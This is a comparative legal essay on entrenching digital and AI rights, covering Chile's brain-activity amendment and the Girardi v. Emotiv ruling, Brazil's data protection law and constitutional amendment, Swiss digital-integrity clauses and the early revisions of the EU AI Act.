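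In 2016 a group of German politicians, academics and writers published a draft Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights for the EU. It would have allowed only humans to make decisions that affect fundamental rights. It also called for action against online hate speech and bullying, which critics thought would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The group removed that wording in a 2018 revision. If the first draft had become part of the Charter, correcting it would have required every member state to agree.

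In 2021 the German novelist and former defence lawyer Ferdinand von Schirach proposed six new Charter rights in a short book, *Jeder Mensch* ("Every Person"). More than 200,000 people signed a petition in support. Under one article, any algorithm that places a burden on people would have to be transparent, verifiable and fair, and a human would have to take major decisions. Another would ban the surveillance and manipulation of people through their data. A third would let anyone sue in the EU's courts over systematic violations of the Charter.

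The proposed right to sue addresses a weakness in the current system, which is that individuals can rarely ask the EU's courts directly to annul a law. This is partly why the data retention directive stayed in force for eight years. But the right could bring the courts more cases than they can handle, and judges would have to decide when violations become systematic.

The sentence on human decisions is riskier, for the same reason as a guarantee that a human doctor makes every diagnosis. Some defibrillators analyse a patient's heartbeat and give a shock without waiting for anyone to press a button. Whether to shock someone is a major decision, but waiting for a human could kill the patient. The legislature could probably exempt such devices under Article 52, whose test would also apply to new rights, but it would have to justify each exemption. The word "fair" is also ambiguous. A credit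 model can be equally accurate for two groups and still wrongly reject more good borrowers from one of them, and the text doesn't specify which kind of fairness counts.

Parts of the AI article also duplicate the GDPR. Entrenching them would protect people if a later legislature repealed Article 22 of the GDPR, which is a better argument for the proposal than any gap in current law. But the proposal is unlikely to succeed, because any treaty revision would need the support of governments that disagree about many issues besides AI. Parliament's call for a general revision of the treaties in November 2023 passed by only 291 votes to 274.

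In December 2022 the EU's institutions signed a European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, which includes commitments on transparent algorithms and human oversight of AI. They could agree on it without revising the EU treaties, but it is a weaker instrument because nobody can sue to enforce it.

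## Brain activity in Chile's constitution and personal data in Brazil's

Chile and Brazil have both recently added information rights to their constitutions. Chile gave brain activity constitutional protection in 2021 and still has no detailed statute on it. Brazil, by contrast, started with a statute. It passed a general data protection law in 2018, and its Congress made data protection a constitutional right in 2022. Chile also started with a statute for ordinary personal data.

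| | Chile, brain activity | Chile, personal data | Brazil, personal data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Bill pending since 2020 | 1999, overhauled in 2024 | 2018 |
| Constitutional text | 2021 | 2018 | 2022 |
| Leading Supreme Court ruling | 2023 | 2023 (same case) | 2020 |

### Chile's 2021 amendment

The amendment, published as Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), added two sentences to the article that protects life and physical and psychological integrity. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and integrity. The second, an enabling clause, requires the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people, "especially safeguarding brain activity, as well as the information coming from it".

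Five senators from across the political spectrum, led by Guido Girardi, a doctor, proposed the amendment in October 2020. Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024) reproduces their reasons. Governments and companies were investing billions in brain research, and a few weeks earlier Elon Musk's company Neuralink had shown a wireless implant recording a pig's brain activity. The senators feared that tools built to treat deafness or Parkinson's disease would also let outsiders read or manipulate minds. They argued that holding people legally responsible depends on assuming they act freely, and that a technology that could make them act against their will would undermine that assumption. Existing treaties dealt with science only in scattered provisions, few of them binding.

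The senators drew on the work of Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist who had proposed five "neurorights": mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to cognitive enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms. None of the five appears by name in the final text. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) attributes this to the difficulty of defining words such as "mind" and "thoughts".

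At the time, amending the rights chapter required approval by two-thirds of the members of each house. The Senate approved the text by 39 votes to 0, with 43 senators in office, and the lower house approved the proposal in general by 143 to 0 with one abstention. Under the Senate's version, the legislature only had to "tend" towards safeguarding brain activity. The final text requires the legislature to safeguard brain activity and lets it impose restrictions as well as conditions.

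The amendment may have been easier to pass than detailed rules would have been. During the Senate debate, Senator Alejandro Navarro complained that his bill to stop employers from using workers' genetic tests against them had been stuck in the lower house since 2014. Senator Ricardo Lagos Weber acknowledged that some people would see little point in amending a constitution that Chile was about to replace. Voters rejected replacement drafts in 2022 and 2023, so the clause survived. But it is less entrenched than it was, because Congress lowered the threshold for constitutional amendments to four-sevenths in 2022.

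### *Girardi v. Emotiv*

Emotiv, a company based in San Francisco, sells a headset called Insight that measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Its software turns the signals into scores for things like stress and attention, and lets users move objects on a screen with "mental commands". Girardi bought one after the amendment passed. He accepted the terms, opened an account and chose the free licence. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and the licence did not let him export them.

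Girardi sued under a fast procedure that Chile's constitution provides to protect certain rights. He argued that the storage exposed him to hacking, re-identification and the sale of his brain data, and that Emotiv kept data for research even after a user closed an account. He relied on his constitutional rights to psychological integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience and property, and on the 1999 data protection statute. He wanted Emotiv to delete his data and change its privacy policy, and to stop selling the headset in Chile until it did.

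Emotiv replied that he had consented at each stage and could have withdrawn his consent. It added that the headset was not a medical device, that he had shown no harm, and that the company anonymised any data it used for research.

The Santiago appeals court rejected the claim in May 2023 (Pino Pino, 2025, *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre "neuroderechos"*). The judges found that Girardi had described only hypothetical risks, and that Emotiv had complied with the data protection statute. They still told the company to delete his data within 15 days, because it had said it was willing to.

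Chile's Supreme Court reversed that judgment on 9 August 2023. It held that selling the headset without all the relevant authorisations, and before the health authority had evaluated it, violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy. According to SCJN's *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), a summary by Mexico's Supreme Court, the Chilean judges thought the state should examine a technology of this kind before anyone sells it, because brain activity had until then been entirely private or a matter for doctors. They made two orders:

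- Emotiv had to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset.
- The public health institute and the customs authority had to assess the headset and make sure that its sale, its use and the handling of its data complied with the law.

The court did not order a new privacy policy or ban sales, and the deletion order covered only Girardi's data.

### How much the new clause contributed

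Yuste told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the ruling was "a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence." The Foundation described the decision as based on the 2021 provision, but Pino Pino thinks it was really a data protection case. The judges quoted the provision and called it a direct mandate of protection, but never worked out what it required.

Older law can explain most of the result. The constitution already protected integrity and privacy, and had included a right to data protection since 2018. The appeals court had ordered the deletion without using the new clause. The Supreme Court also relied on a 2006 statute on research with human subjects, reasoning from it that agreeing to a product's terms is not consent to research, even if the company anonymises the data. The lack of customs paperwork was also a problem under existing regulations.

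The clause probably mattered most to the requirement that the state review such a device before sale, since the health regulations did not clearly require that. But this part of the ruling had little effect. In 2024 the public health institute concluded that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that this put the headset outside the institute's ordinary powers. The judges had found a duty to supervise consumer brain technology, but no statute made any agency responsible for doing so.

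The Stanford article also notes that the ruling dealt with stored recordings and did not settle the status of what software infers from them. An employer might, for example, receive a daily concentration score for each worker without ever seeing the brain signals. The words "information coming from it" seem to cover the score, but they don't determine whether the employer needs consent, how long it may keep the scores or which authority handles complaints.

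### The missing statute

The senators filed a bill with detailed rules at about the same time as the amendment. The Senate passed the bill, but the lower house has not. Belisario and colleagues thought it was unlikely to be revived, but a lower-house committee took it up again in April 2026 and invited Yuste to give evidence. It was still pending after those hearings, according to Stanford Law School. Spain took 14 years to pass the statute that its computing clause called for, so a five-year wait is not unusual.

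Legislators have also used the clause outside neurotechnology. In July 2026 the same committee gave general approval to three bills on children and digital platforms. One of them, on the responsibility of algorithms, invokes the constitutional protection of brain activity, according to CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?* (2026). This is a broad reading, since the clause's sponsors presented it as a response to neurotechnology and social media apps do not measure brain signals. It could help the clause stay relevant, but it also shows how uncertain the clause's limits are, because almost anything a person does on a phone involves brain activity.

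### Objections and replies

Belisario and colleagues argue that the amendment was redundant. In their view, a machine that reads thoughts threatens the existing right to privacy without creating a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. They would rather have courts apply technology-neutral rights to new devices. Pablo de Lora, a Spanish legal philosopher, questions whether brain data deserves special treatment. In his newspaper column *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos* (2026), he asks whether such data can be traced to an individual as DNA can.

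The main reply is that data protection law may not cover all brain data. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, argue that such data can reveal very intimate things but does not always count as personal data, so neurorights are also needed. Emotiv's defence gives this some support, because data protection law usually stops applying once a company has anonymised a recording, whereas the Chilean clause does not require the information to identify anyone. The sponsors also answered the claim that no new right was needed by noting that privacy was itself a new right when two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued for it in 1890.

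A more practical objection is that the rules could harm patients. The pending bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that it could cover electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and the monitoring of patients' brains during surgery. It would also require explicit consent in advance. A doctor treating a stroke often can't get consent, and someone who is completely paralysed may need a brain-computer interface to communicate a decision. Belisario and colleagues warn that the bill could leave such patients isolated and hold back research that might help them.

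This objection is strong, but it applies to the bill. The constitutional clause doesn't require consent for every procedure, and Congress can rewrite a bad definition in the bill before or after passing it. If the senators had put their consent rule in the constitution, correcting it would have needed a supermajority. Leaving the details to statute therefore avoided the worst risk of amending the constitution early, but it also left people without detailed protection.

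Belisario and colleagues would keep most of the rules out of statutes as well. They prefer technical guidelines and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under temporary rules that officials can adjust.

### Neural data in Colorado and California

Two US states protected brain data in 2024 by adding it to the list of sensitive data in their general privacy statutes. Neither needed a constitutional amendment, although one of them, California, has a constitutional right to privacy. Both statutes already had definitions, exceptions and an enforcement authority, so the legislatures had little to add.

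In April 2024, Colorado's governor signed a law that added a new category of sensitive data to the state's privacy act, including measurements of a person's brain or nerve activity. Companies covered by the act generally need consent before they process sensitive data. But the new category covers only data that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification. A meditation app that reads brain waves to score how calm a user is may not be using them to identify anyone, so it could fall outside the law.

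California's law followed in September. It has no identification requirement, but it excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a guess about someone's mood from how they type. It is also weaker because companies generally don't need consent before using sensitive data, although people can tell them to limit that use. In 2025 Connecticut adopted a third definition, limited to the central nervous system.

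Because these are ordinary statutes, Colorado can copy California's wording if its own definition proves too narrow, but it can repeal the protection just as easily.

### Brazil's data protection statute

Brazil's 1988 constitution already protected private life and let people see and correct records that public bodies held about them. In August 2018 Congress passed the General Data Protection Law (LGPD in Portuguese), which resembles the EU's GDPR. The law binds companies and public bodies, and most of it took effect in September 2020.

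The law originally entitled people to have a human review any decision affecting their interests that software had made on its own. President Michel Temer removed the reference to a human in December 2018. Congress tried to restore a form of human review the following year, but Temer's successor, Jair Bolsonaro, vetoed it and Congress did not override the veto. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but the company may have software do it. The right to human review disappeared before the law took effect, which is the kind of erosion that supporters of entrenchment warn about.

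### The 2020 ruling and the 2022 amendment

In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it. The measure ordered phone companies to give the national statistics institute the names, phone numbers and addresses of all their customers, so that the institute could survey people by phone instead of door to door.

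Brazil's Supreme Court suspended the measure by 10 votes to 1 that May. The judges objected that it did not clearly explain how the institute would use the data and lacked adequate safeguards against leaks and misuse. The LGPD was not yet in force, and the constitution had no clause on data protection. The court derived a separate right to data protection from the existing guarantees of dignity, privacy and access to records. Spain's Constitutional Court had done much the same 20 years earlier, using a sentence about computing in Spain's constitution.

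Congress was already considering an amendment, which a senator had proposed in 2019. Amending Brazil's constitution takes three-fifths of each house in two rounds of voting, with no referendum. Constitutional Amendment 115 took effect in February 2022 and made three changes:

- It added a right to the protection of personal data, "including in digital media", to the list of fundamental rights.
- It gave the federal government the task of organising and supervising data protection.
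- It gave the federal government exclusive power to legislate on the subject.

The first change wrote down what the Supreme Court had already decided. This still had some value, because a later court can overturn a precedent more easily than it can ignore the constitution's text. The constitution also forbids amendments that tend to abolish individual rights, which probably makes the new right permanent. But the text guarantees the right "under the terms of the law", so its content still depends heavily on the LGPD. The new text doesn't mention automated decisions, and it did not bring back human review.

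The rules on federal power may have changed more. Before 2022, a Brazilian state could argue that a privacy law was a form of consumer protection, on which states may legislate. Now it needs federal permission to regulate data protection, so Brazilian states cannot experiment as Colorado and California did. Companies get one set of rules, but if Brazil's Congress is slow to act on AI systems that use personal data, the states can do little about it. The US Congress can end preemption by amending a statute. Brazil has put a similar limit on states in its constitution, though its Congress may pass a special statute that lets them legislate on specific questions.

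The right came up again in September 2022, when the Supreme Court reviewed a 2019 decree that let federal bodies share citizens' data widely. One of the two cases began after the intelligence agency sought the records of about 76 million licensed drivers. The judges allowed sharing only for a specific and legitimate purpose, with no more data than necessary and in compliance with the LGPD. They also required changes to the oversight committee, which consisted only of government officials. The amendment supported this result, but the court could probably have reached it from its 2020 ruling and the LGPD alone.

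For AI, the statute has so far been more useful than the constitutional text. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI models. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly what it was doing and make it easier for them to object. The authority could act within weeks of Meta's new privacy policy because the LGPD gave it that power, whereas Chile's health institute had found that it had no jurisdiction over a headset.

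### Brain data in Rio Grande do Sul

In December 2023 the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul added protection for mental integrity and brain activity to the part of its constitution on science and technology. The clause can guide the research that the state funds and the technology that its public bodies use. But if the state relied on it to regulate how headset companies handle brain data, the companies could reply that under Amendment 115 only the federal government may legislate on that. A national amendment would avoid this problem, and a proposal filed in Brazil's Senate in 2023 would add both mental integrity and algorithmic transparency to the federal list of rights.

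### The order of steps for AI rules

Chile's experience suggests that a legislature planning to put an AI right in the constitution before passing a statute should also decide who will enforce it. A court can order a company to delete one person's data, but it cannot easily inspect products or answer thousands of complaints. A deadline for the implementing statute might help, though Mexico's Congress took about a year to pass a vaping law that was due in 180 days. A temporary rule that applies until the statute passes would be more reliable, because people would have some protection even if the legislature did nothing.

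Legislating first, as Brazil did, lets lawmakers test definitions and set up an authority before they entrench anything. But by the time they do, the statute may have lost its most important protections. To secure human review, Brazil's Congress would have had to name it in the amendment. It may instead restore human review by statute, since an AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 includes a right to it for high-risk systems.

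Two countries are not enough to show that the order of steps caused these results. Brazil could copy much of its law from Europe, while Chile was regulating a field in which hardly any country had rules. In this respect, automated decisions about credit or jobs are closer to Brazil's situation, because lawmakers can draw on decades of data protection law, while general rules for AI are closer to Chile's. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that Chile's government was preparing in September 2026 to replace the preventive, European-style approach of its own AI bill with a more flexible one. The bill advanced in the Senate in November (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*, 2026). The 2021 clause is general enough to allow either approach.

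## The right to digital integrity in Swiss cantons

Chile's constitution protects one kind of information. Each of Switzerland's 26 cantons has its own constitution, and some have considered adding a much broader right to "digital integrity", meant to protect a person's whole digital life. Voters in Geneva and Neuchâtel approved it by very large majorities. Zurich's voters rejected a version that included a right not to be judged by a machine.

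### Harm to the person

The Swiss federal constitution protects physical and mental integrity. More than a decade ago, Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party, had the idea of adding digital integrity. According to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*, he thinks people should have digital rights because they are people, not because they own data, so that a claim could rest on the harm someone has suffered. He wants this to "reverse the burden of proof", since few people can show a court exactly how someone misused their data.

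Suppose a welfare office leaks its files, and a client then loses a flat a landlord had promised her. Under ordinary data protection law, she might have to find out which record leaked and how. Under Roussel's approach, she could presumably start by showing the harm, and the office would have to show that it had handled her data properly.

Treating data as part of the person could also limit what people can sign away. Owners can let others use their property, and most people let websites use their data by clicking a button. The law is much stricter about what people can agree to have done to their bodies. If it treated data similarly, clicking a button might not count as valid consent.

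### The Geneva and Neuchâtel clauses

Geneva's parliament approved the new Article 21A in September 2022, and 94.21% of voters accepted it on 18 June 2023. Under Grand Conseil de Genève's *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (2022), everyone has a right to digital integrity, which includes:

- protection against the abusive processing of data about their digital life;
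- security in the digital space;
- an offline life;
- being forgotten.

The canton may have personal data processed abroad only where the protection is adequate, and it must promote digital inclusion.

The clause only partly follows Roussel's idea. It has no rule on the burden of proof, and the article before it already protected people against the abusive use of their data. An earlier draft, quoted in a document from the République et canton de Genève, would have protected people from having their data exploited without their knowledge. That test was clearer, because a judge can usually establish whether the person knew. The word "abusive" covers more kinds of misuse, but judges have to decide what counts as abusive.

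The right to an offline life is the most original part. It means that the canton cannot offer its services only online. But in a debate recorded in Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025), Zurich's justice minister, Jacqueline Fehr, reported that people in Geneva had mainly taken it to mean that employees could go offline at the weekend.

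Neuchâtel's voters approved a similar clause in November 2024, with 91.5% in favour. It too covers data misuse, the right to be forgotten and the right to an offline life.

Neither clause applies between private parties. Federal law alone governs how companies handle personal data, so a canton can bind only its own authorities and its municipalities. The federal government (Conseil fédéral) made this point about Geneva's clause in its *Message concernant la garantie des constitutions révisées* (2024), when it examined whether the clause complied with federal law. Someone in Geneva could use the clause against the canton's tax office, for example, but not against a bank or a social network.

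The clause partly entrenched what the canton was already doing. Alexander Barclay, Geneva's delegate for digital policy, told Swissinfo that it brings together elements of existing law, including a directive that public services be available both online and offline. Eighteen months after the vote, a petition to the cantonal parliament, *Pour le respect par l'Etat de Genève de l'intégrité numérique dans l'éducation* (Grand Conseil de Genève, 2024), demanded that Geneva apply the right to pupils in state schools "without further delay". It objected to the canton's creation of an online account for every child from primary school onwards.

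In March 2024, voters in Valais rejected a draft constitution that included a right to digital integrity. Because they were voting on the entire constitution, the result is weak evidence of their views on that right.

### Zurich's right not to be judged by a machine

The Pirate Party went further in Zurich with an initiative demanding a right to digital integrity and six rights derived from it, partly because AI makes new forms of surveillance possible, such as facial recognition and social scoring. The initiative needed 6,000 signatures and received more than 9,800 valid ones, according to Kanton Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung* (2025). The campaigners submitted it as a general proposal, so the canton would still have had to draft the constitutional text if voters had approved it.

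The initiative did not define "judged by a machine". According to the Zurich government's report *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2024), the phrase covered only decisions that software makes without human involvement and that affect someone's fundamental rights. It would apparently not have covered decisions by an official who approved every recommendation from a program without reading the file. The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in its *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores.

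The government also argued that it was already meeting this demand. It had proposed a new data protection act that would require public bodies to publish a register of the algorithmic systems they use, if these could affect fundamental rights. But a register would not entitle someone whose application the software has rejected to have an official look at it. Federal law already lets people ask for a human review of many fully automated decisions by companies, so the initiative could have filled a gap for decisions by the canton.

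### The objection to absolute wording

The government objected more broadly that the initiative stated its demands in absolute terms, whereas legislation has to weigh competing interests. Fehr gave the example of the right to be forgotten. Swiss authorities once placed many people in institutions without a trial, and historians could investigate this only because archives had kept the files. Zurich deals with the conflict by statute. Its archive keeps about 2% of the records that public bodies offer it and restricts access to them for a set period, and the rest must be destroyed.

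The government had similar objections to other rights on the list. If the tax office could use data only with people's consent, anyone could avoid a tax assessment by refusing. If the right not to be "monitored, measured and analysed" were read broadly, the canton would need an act of parliament to record its employees' working hours or analyse network traffic to stop a cyberattack. A right to an offline life would require universities to offer enrolment and course materials on paper, and it would prevent the canton from carrying out its plan to make lawyers file documents electronically from January 2026.

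Some of these readings are extreme, as the government acknowledged. Swiss law also allows the state to limit fundamental rights under a test much like the EU Charter's, and that test would have applied to the new rights. The government conceded this for the right to an offline life. But its main reason for online-only services was to save money, which courts seldom accept as grounds for limiting a right. The initiative therefore left some room for competing interests, but little for administrative efficiency.

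### The counter-proposal and the vote

Parliament rejected the initiative by 170 votes to 5 in May 2025 but approved a softer alternative by 100 to 75. The table compares the two, as set out in Kantonsrat Zürich's *Gegenvorschlag zur Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025).

| Initiative | Counter-proposal |
| --- | --- |
| A right not to be judged by a machine | As a rule, a person and not an algorithm alone takes decisions that restrict constitutional rights |
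| A right not to be monitored, measured and analysed | A right "in principle" not to be permanently monitored, measured and analysed |
| A right to an offline life | A right to use state services by non-digital means, with exceptions set by statute |
| A right to information security | The same |
| A right to be forgotten | No equivalent |
| Protection from the use of data about one's digital life without consent | No equivalent |

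The counter-proposal also made the canton responsible for safeguarding fundamental rights in the digital space.

The words "as a rule" would have let the legislature fully automate some decisions, such as routine parking fines. They would also have weakened the right, because they set no limit on the number of exceptions. Benjamin Krähenmann of the Greens told parliament that a human should always take the final decision, but the text he supported did not require that.

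Gabriel Mäder of the Green Liberals also supported the counter-proposal, although he hoped nobody would need non-digital services in ten or twenty years. A statute with a sunset clause would have suited that hope better than a permanent constitutional right.

Supporters of the counter-proposal expected voters to back it. Krähenmann predicted a crushing defeat for the parties that opposed both texts, pointing to the results in Geneva and Neuchâtel. But Zurich's voters rejected both the initiative and the counter-proposal on 30 November 2025 (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse* (2025)). Universität Freiburg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025) puts the no vote at 74.61% on the initiative and 55.63% on the counter-proposal. Asked which text they would prefer if both passed, 72.06%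 chose the counter-proposal.

Party positions probably explain much of the difference from Geneva and Neuchâtel, where the parties supported the right almost unanimously. In Zurich, the government and two large parties, the right-wing SVP and the liberal FDP, opposed both texts. They warned of higher costs and argued that the subject belonged at the federal level. The longer list of rights also gave opponents more to attack, though this explains the defeat of the initiative better than that of the counter-proposal.

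### Whether the right adds anything

Federal lawmakers had already refused in December 2023 to take up a proposal to add digital integrity to the federal constitution, mostly because they thought existing law was sufficient. Damien Cottier, an FDP member, called the right "more symbolic than useful". In September 2024 the lower house nevertheless asked the federal government to report on gaps in the protection of individual rights online, and to consider a constitutional clause as one way to fill them.

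Two law professors at the University of Neuchâtel, Florence Guillaume and Pascal Mahon, disagree about whether the right is needed. They co-edited *Le droit à l'intégrité numérique* (2020), in which Mahon considers whether the right is a real innovation or just an evolution of existing law. He thinks the federal right to life and personal freedom already covers violations of digital integrity in general. Guillaume thinks the digital world needs a right of its own because it has its own rules and dynamics, especially for reputation, identity and data.

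Barclay responds to the charge of vagueness by saying that judges will develop the right case by case, as they have other human rights. He told Swissinfo that because technology changes so fast, "you wouldn't really want to nail down a stiff, detailed definition". He also thinks a constitutional right can change how officials and the public think about the subject in a way that an ordinary law might not.

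Spain's experience with its computer clause shows that judges can do what Barclay hopes. But judges could develop the older right to personal freedom in the same way, so his argument supports broad wording more than a new clause. A new clause is most useful where it protects something that judges would struggle to find in the existing text. The right to an offline life is an example, because a paper form protects someone who cannot use a computer even when nobody is misusing her data. A right to a human decision is another. Nicola Yuste, a Social Democrat, told Zurich's parliament that as far as she knew the canton did not yet leave such decisions entirely to algorithms, but that legislators should set a limit anyway.

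Fehr thought that the important decisions would be made in legislation either way. A constitutional sentence cannot settle how much surveillance the police need to fight organised crime, for instance, so parliament would still have to write that into the police act. Isabel Garcia of the FDP worried instead that if each canton wrote its own digital rights, the result would be a patchwork of rules badly suited to such a fast-changing technology.

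### Cash in the federal constitution

On 8 March 2026 Swiss voters added the availability of cash to the federal constitution. The Swiss Freedom Movement had launched an initiative to guarantee that enough coins or banknotes would always be available, and to require a popular vote before any other currency could replace the franc. The federal government (Bundesrat) recommended rejecting it and proposed its own text in *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Ja zu einer unabhängigen, freien Schweizer Währung»* (2024). More than 73% of voters supported the government's text and 45.6% supported the initiative, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026).

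The government's text moved two rules from ordinary legislation into the constitution. One, from the currency act, makes the franc the Swiss currency. The other, from the act on the Swiss National Bank, requires the bank to ensure the supply of cash. Neither rule obliges shops to accept cash, so the bank could keep supplying banknotes even if every shop refused them.

Cash lets people pay without a computer and without leaving a digital record, so the amendment has something in common with the right to an offline life. The amendment was easier to support because it gave the National Bank no new work, whereas Zurich's government had warned that a right to an offline life would require the canton to run paper and online services in parallel.

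### How easy it is to amend Swiss constitutions

Moving the cash rules into the constitution made less difference than it would have in the United States, because Swiss constitutions are fairly easy to amend and voters can also challenge statutes.

| | To change a statute | To change the constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | Parliament decides, but 50,000 citizens can force a popular vote | Parliament or 100,000 citizens propose. A majority of voters and of cantons must approve |
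| Canton of Zurich | Parliament decides, but 3,000 voters can force a popular vote | Parliament or 6,000 voters propose. A majority of voters must approve |

Parliament needs only a simple majority to propose a constitutional change at either the cantonal or the federal level. In Zurich, entrenching a rule therefore mainly means that any change to it automatically goes to a popular vote. At the federal level, a majority of cantons must also agree, which gives small rural cantons more weight. Federal initiatives have put detailed policies into the constitution, such as the 2005 pause on genetically modified crops.

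Mistakes in a constitution are easier to correct when it is easy to amend. Suppose Zurich had adopted the right not to be judged by a machine, and software later proved faster and more accurate than officials at approving housing benefits. Parliament could have proposed an exception by a simple majority and put it to voters on one of the regular voting days, usually held several times a year. In New Hampshire, the same correction would need two supermajorities.

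But the right would also have been easier to remove, and foreign nationals, who make up more than a quarter of Zurich's residents, could not have voted to keep it because they cannot vote in the canton. They include asylum seekers and many others whose lives depend heavily on official decisions. A majority of voters could have let software handle those people's applications while keeping human officials for their own.

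Courts also have less power over federal law than over cantonal law. They must apply federal statutes even if these conflict with the federal constitution, so no judge could set aside an act of parliament that ended the supply of cash. To block it, opponents would have to collect 50,000 signatures and win a popular vote, just as they would have before the amendment. But judges can review cantonal statutes, so someone in Geneva could ask a court to strike down a cantonal law that made a public service available only online.

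## The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI Act, two ordinary laws revised early

The EU and Colorado both passed general AI laws in 2024. By the end of July 2026 the EU had postponed its main duties on companies and Colorado had repealed many of its own, in both cases before anyone had to comply with them. Ordinary legislation can change fast, but whether that is a reason to keep AI rules in statutes depends on whether legislators were correcting mistakes or giving way to pressure.

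### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by the risk of each use, according to a European Parliament briefing. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on high-risk ones such as ranking job applicants, and required little more than disclosure for others, such as chatbots. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can write, translate and program. A company that trains such a model doesn't know whether customers will use it to write poems or rank job applicants, so these models did not fit a scheme based on intended use.

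EU governments were already drafting provisions on general-purpose AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT made the subject central. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. *Risks Without Rights?* (Rangone and Megale, 2025) treats the spread of large language models as a case of a regulation becoming outdated before lawmakers had finished it.

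Negotiators added the chapter in response to new knowledge, and they could do so without starting a new procedure because the bill was still open. Even so, the duties on these models took effect only in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

### What the Commission can change by itself

The legislature made some parts of the AI Act easier to change than others.

| Part of the act | Who can change it |
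| --- | --- |
| Banned practices and the main duties on companies | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal |
| The areas of high-risk use in Annex III, such as employment and education | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Particular uses within those areas | The Commission, by delegated act |
| The computing threshold for models with systemic risk | The Commission, by delegated act |

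The Commission can use delegated acts to amend or supplement the less essential parts of a law. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt them. That power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The Commission could, for instance, expand the education area to include software that awards university scholarships, if that software posed at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission could not add a new area. Rangone and Megale give the example of AI that helps to draft laws, which probably falls outside every existing area. To cover it, the Commission would have to propose that the legislature amend the Act.

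The act presumes that a model may pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations if trained on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ if trained on 20 trillion, which is above it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some of the models the threshold was meant to cover will fall below it. The Commission can then lower the threshold in months, which would be impossible if it were in an EU treaty.

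### The delay to the high-risk rules

The main duties for high-risk systems cover data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covered the GDPR.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Date adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
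| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The uses affected included analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and gave this part of the package "utmost priority", according to EEAS's statement on the final adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Parliament (2026) approved the agreed text on 16 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the original deadline. The process took eight months, compared with more than three years for the act itself.

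For some systems the delay amounts to an exemption, because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when the duties start, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the original dates, a company launching CV-ranking software for private employers in October 2027 would have had to comply from the first sale. Now it can keep selling the same version to new customers indefinitely without complying. Few companies leave their software unchanged for long, but this rule gives them a reason to put off major redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

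### Missing standards or industry pressure

The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the means to comply. The act presumes that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the matching harmonised standard, a technical document from one of Europe's standards bodies. For example, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, and a standard could specify how the maker of CV-ranking software should measure accuracy. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, says that these gaps could have raised costs so much that keeping the 2026 date would not have been justified.

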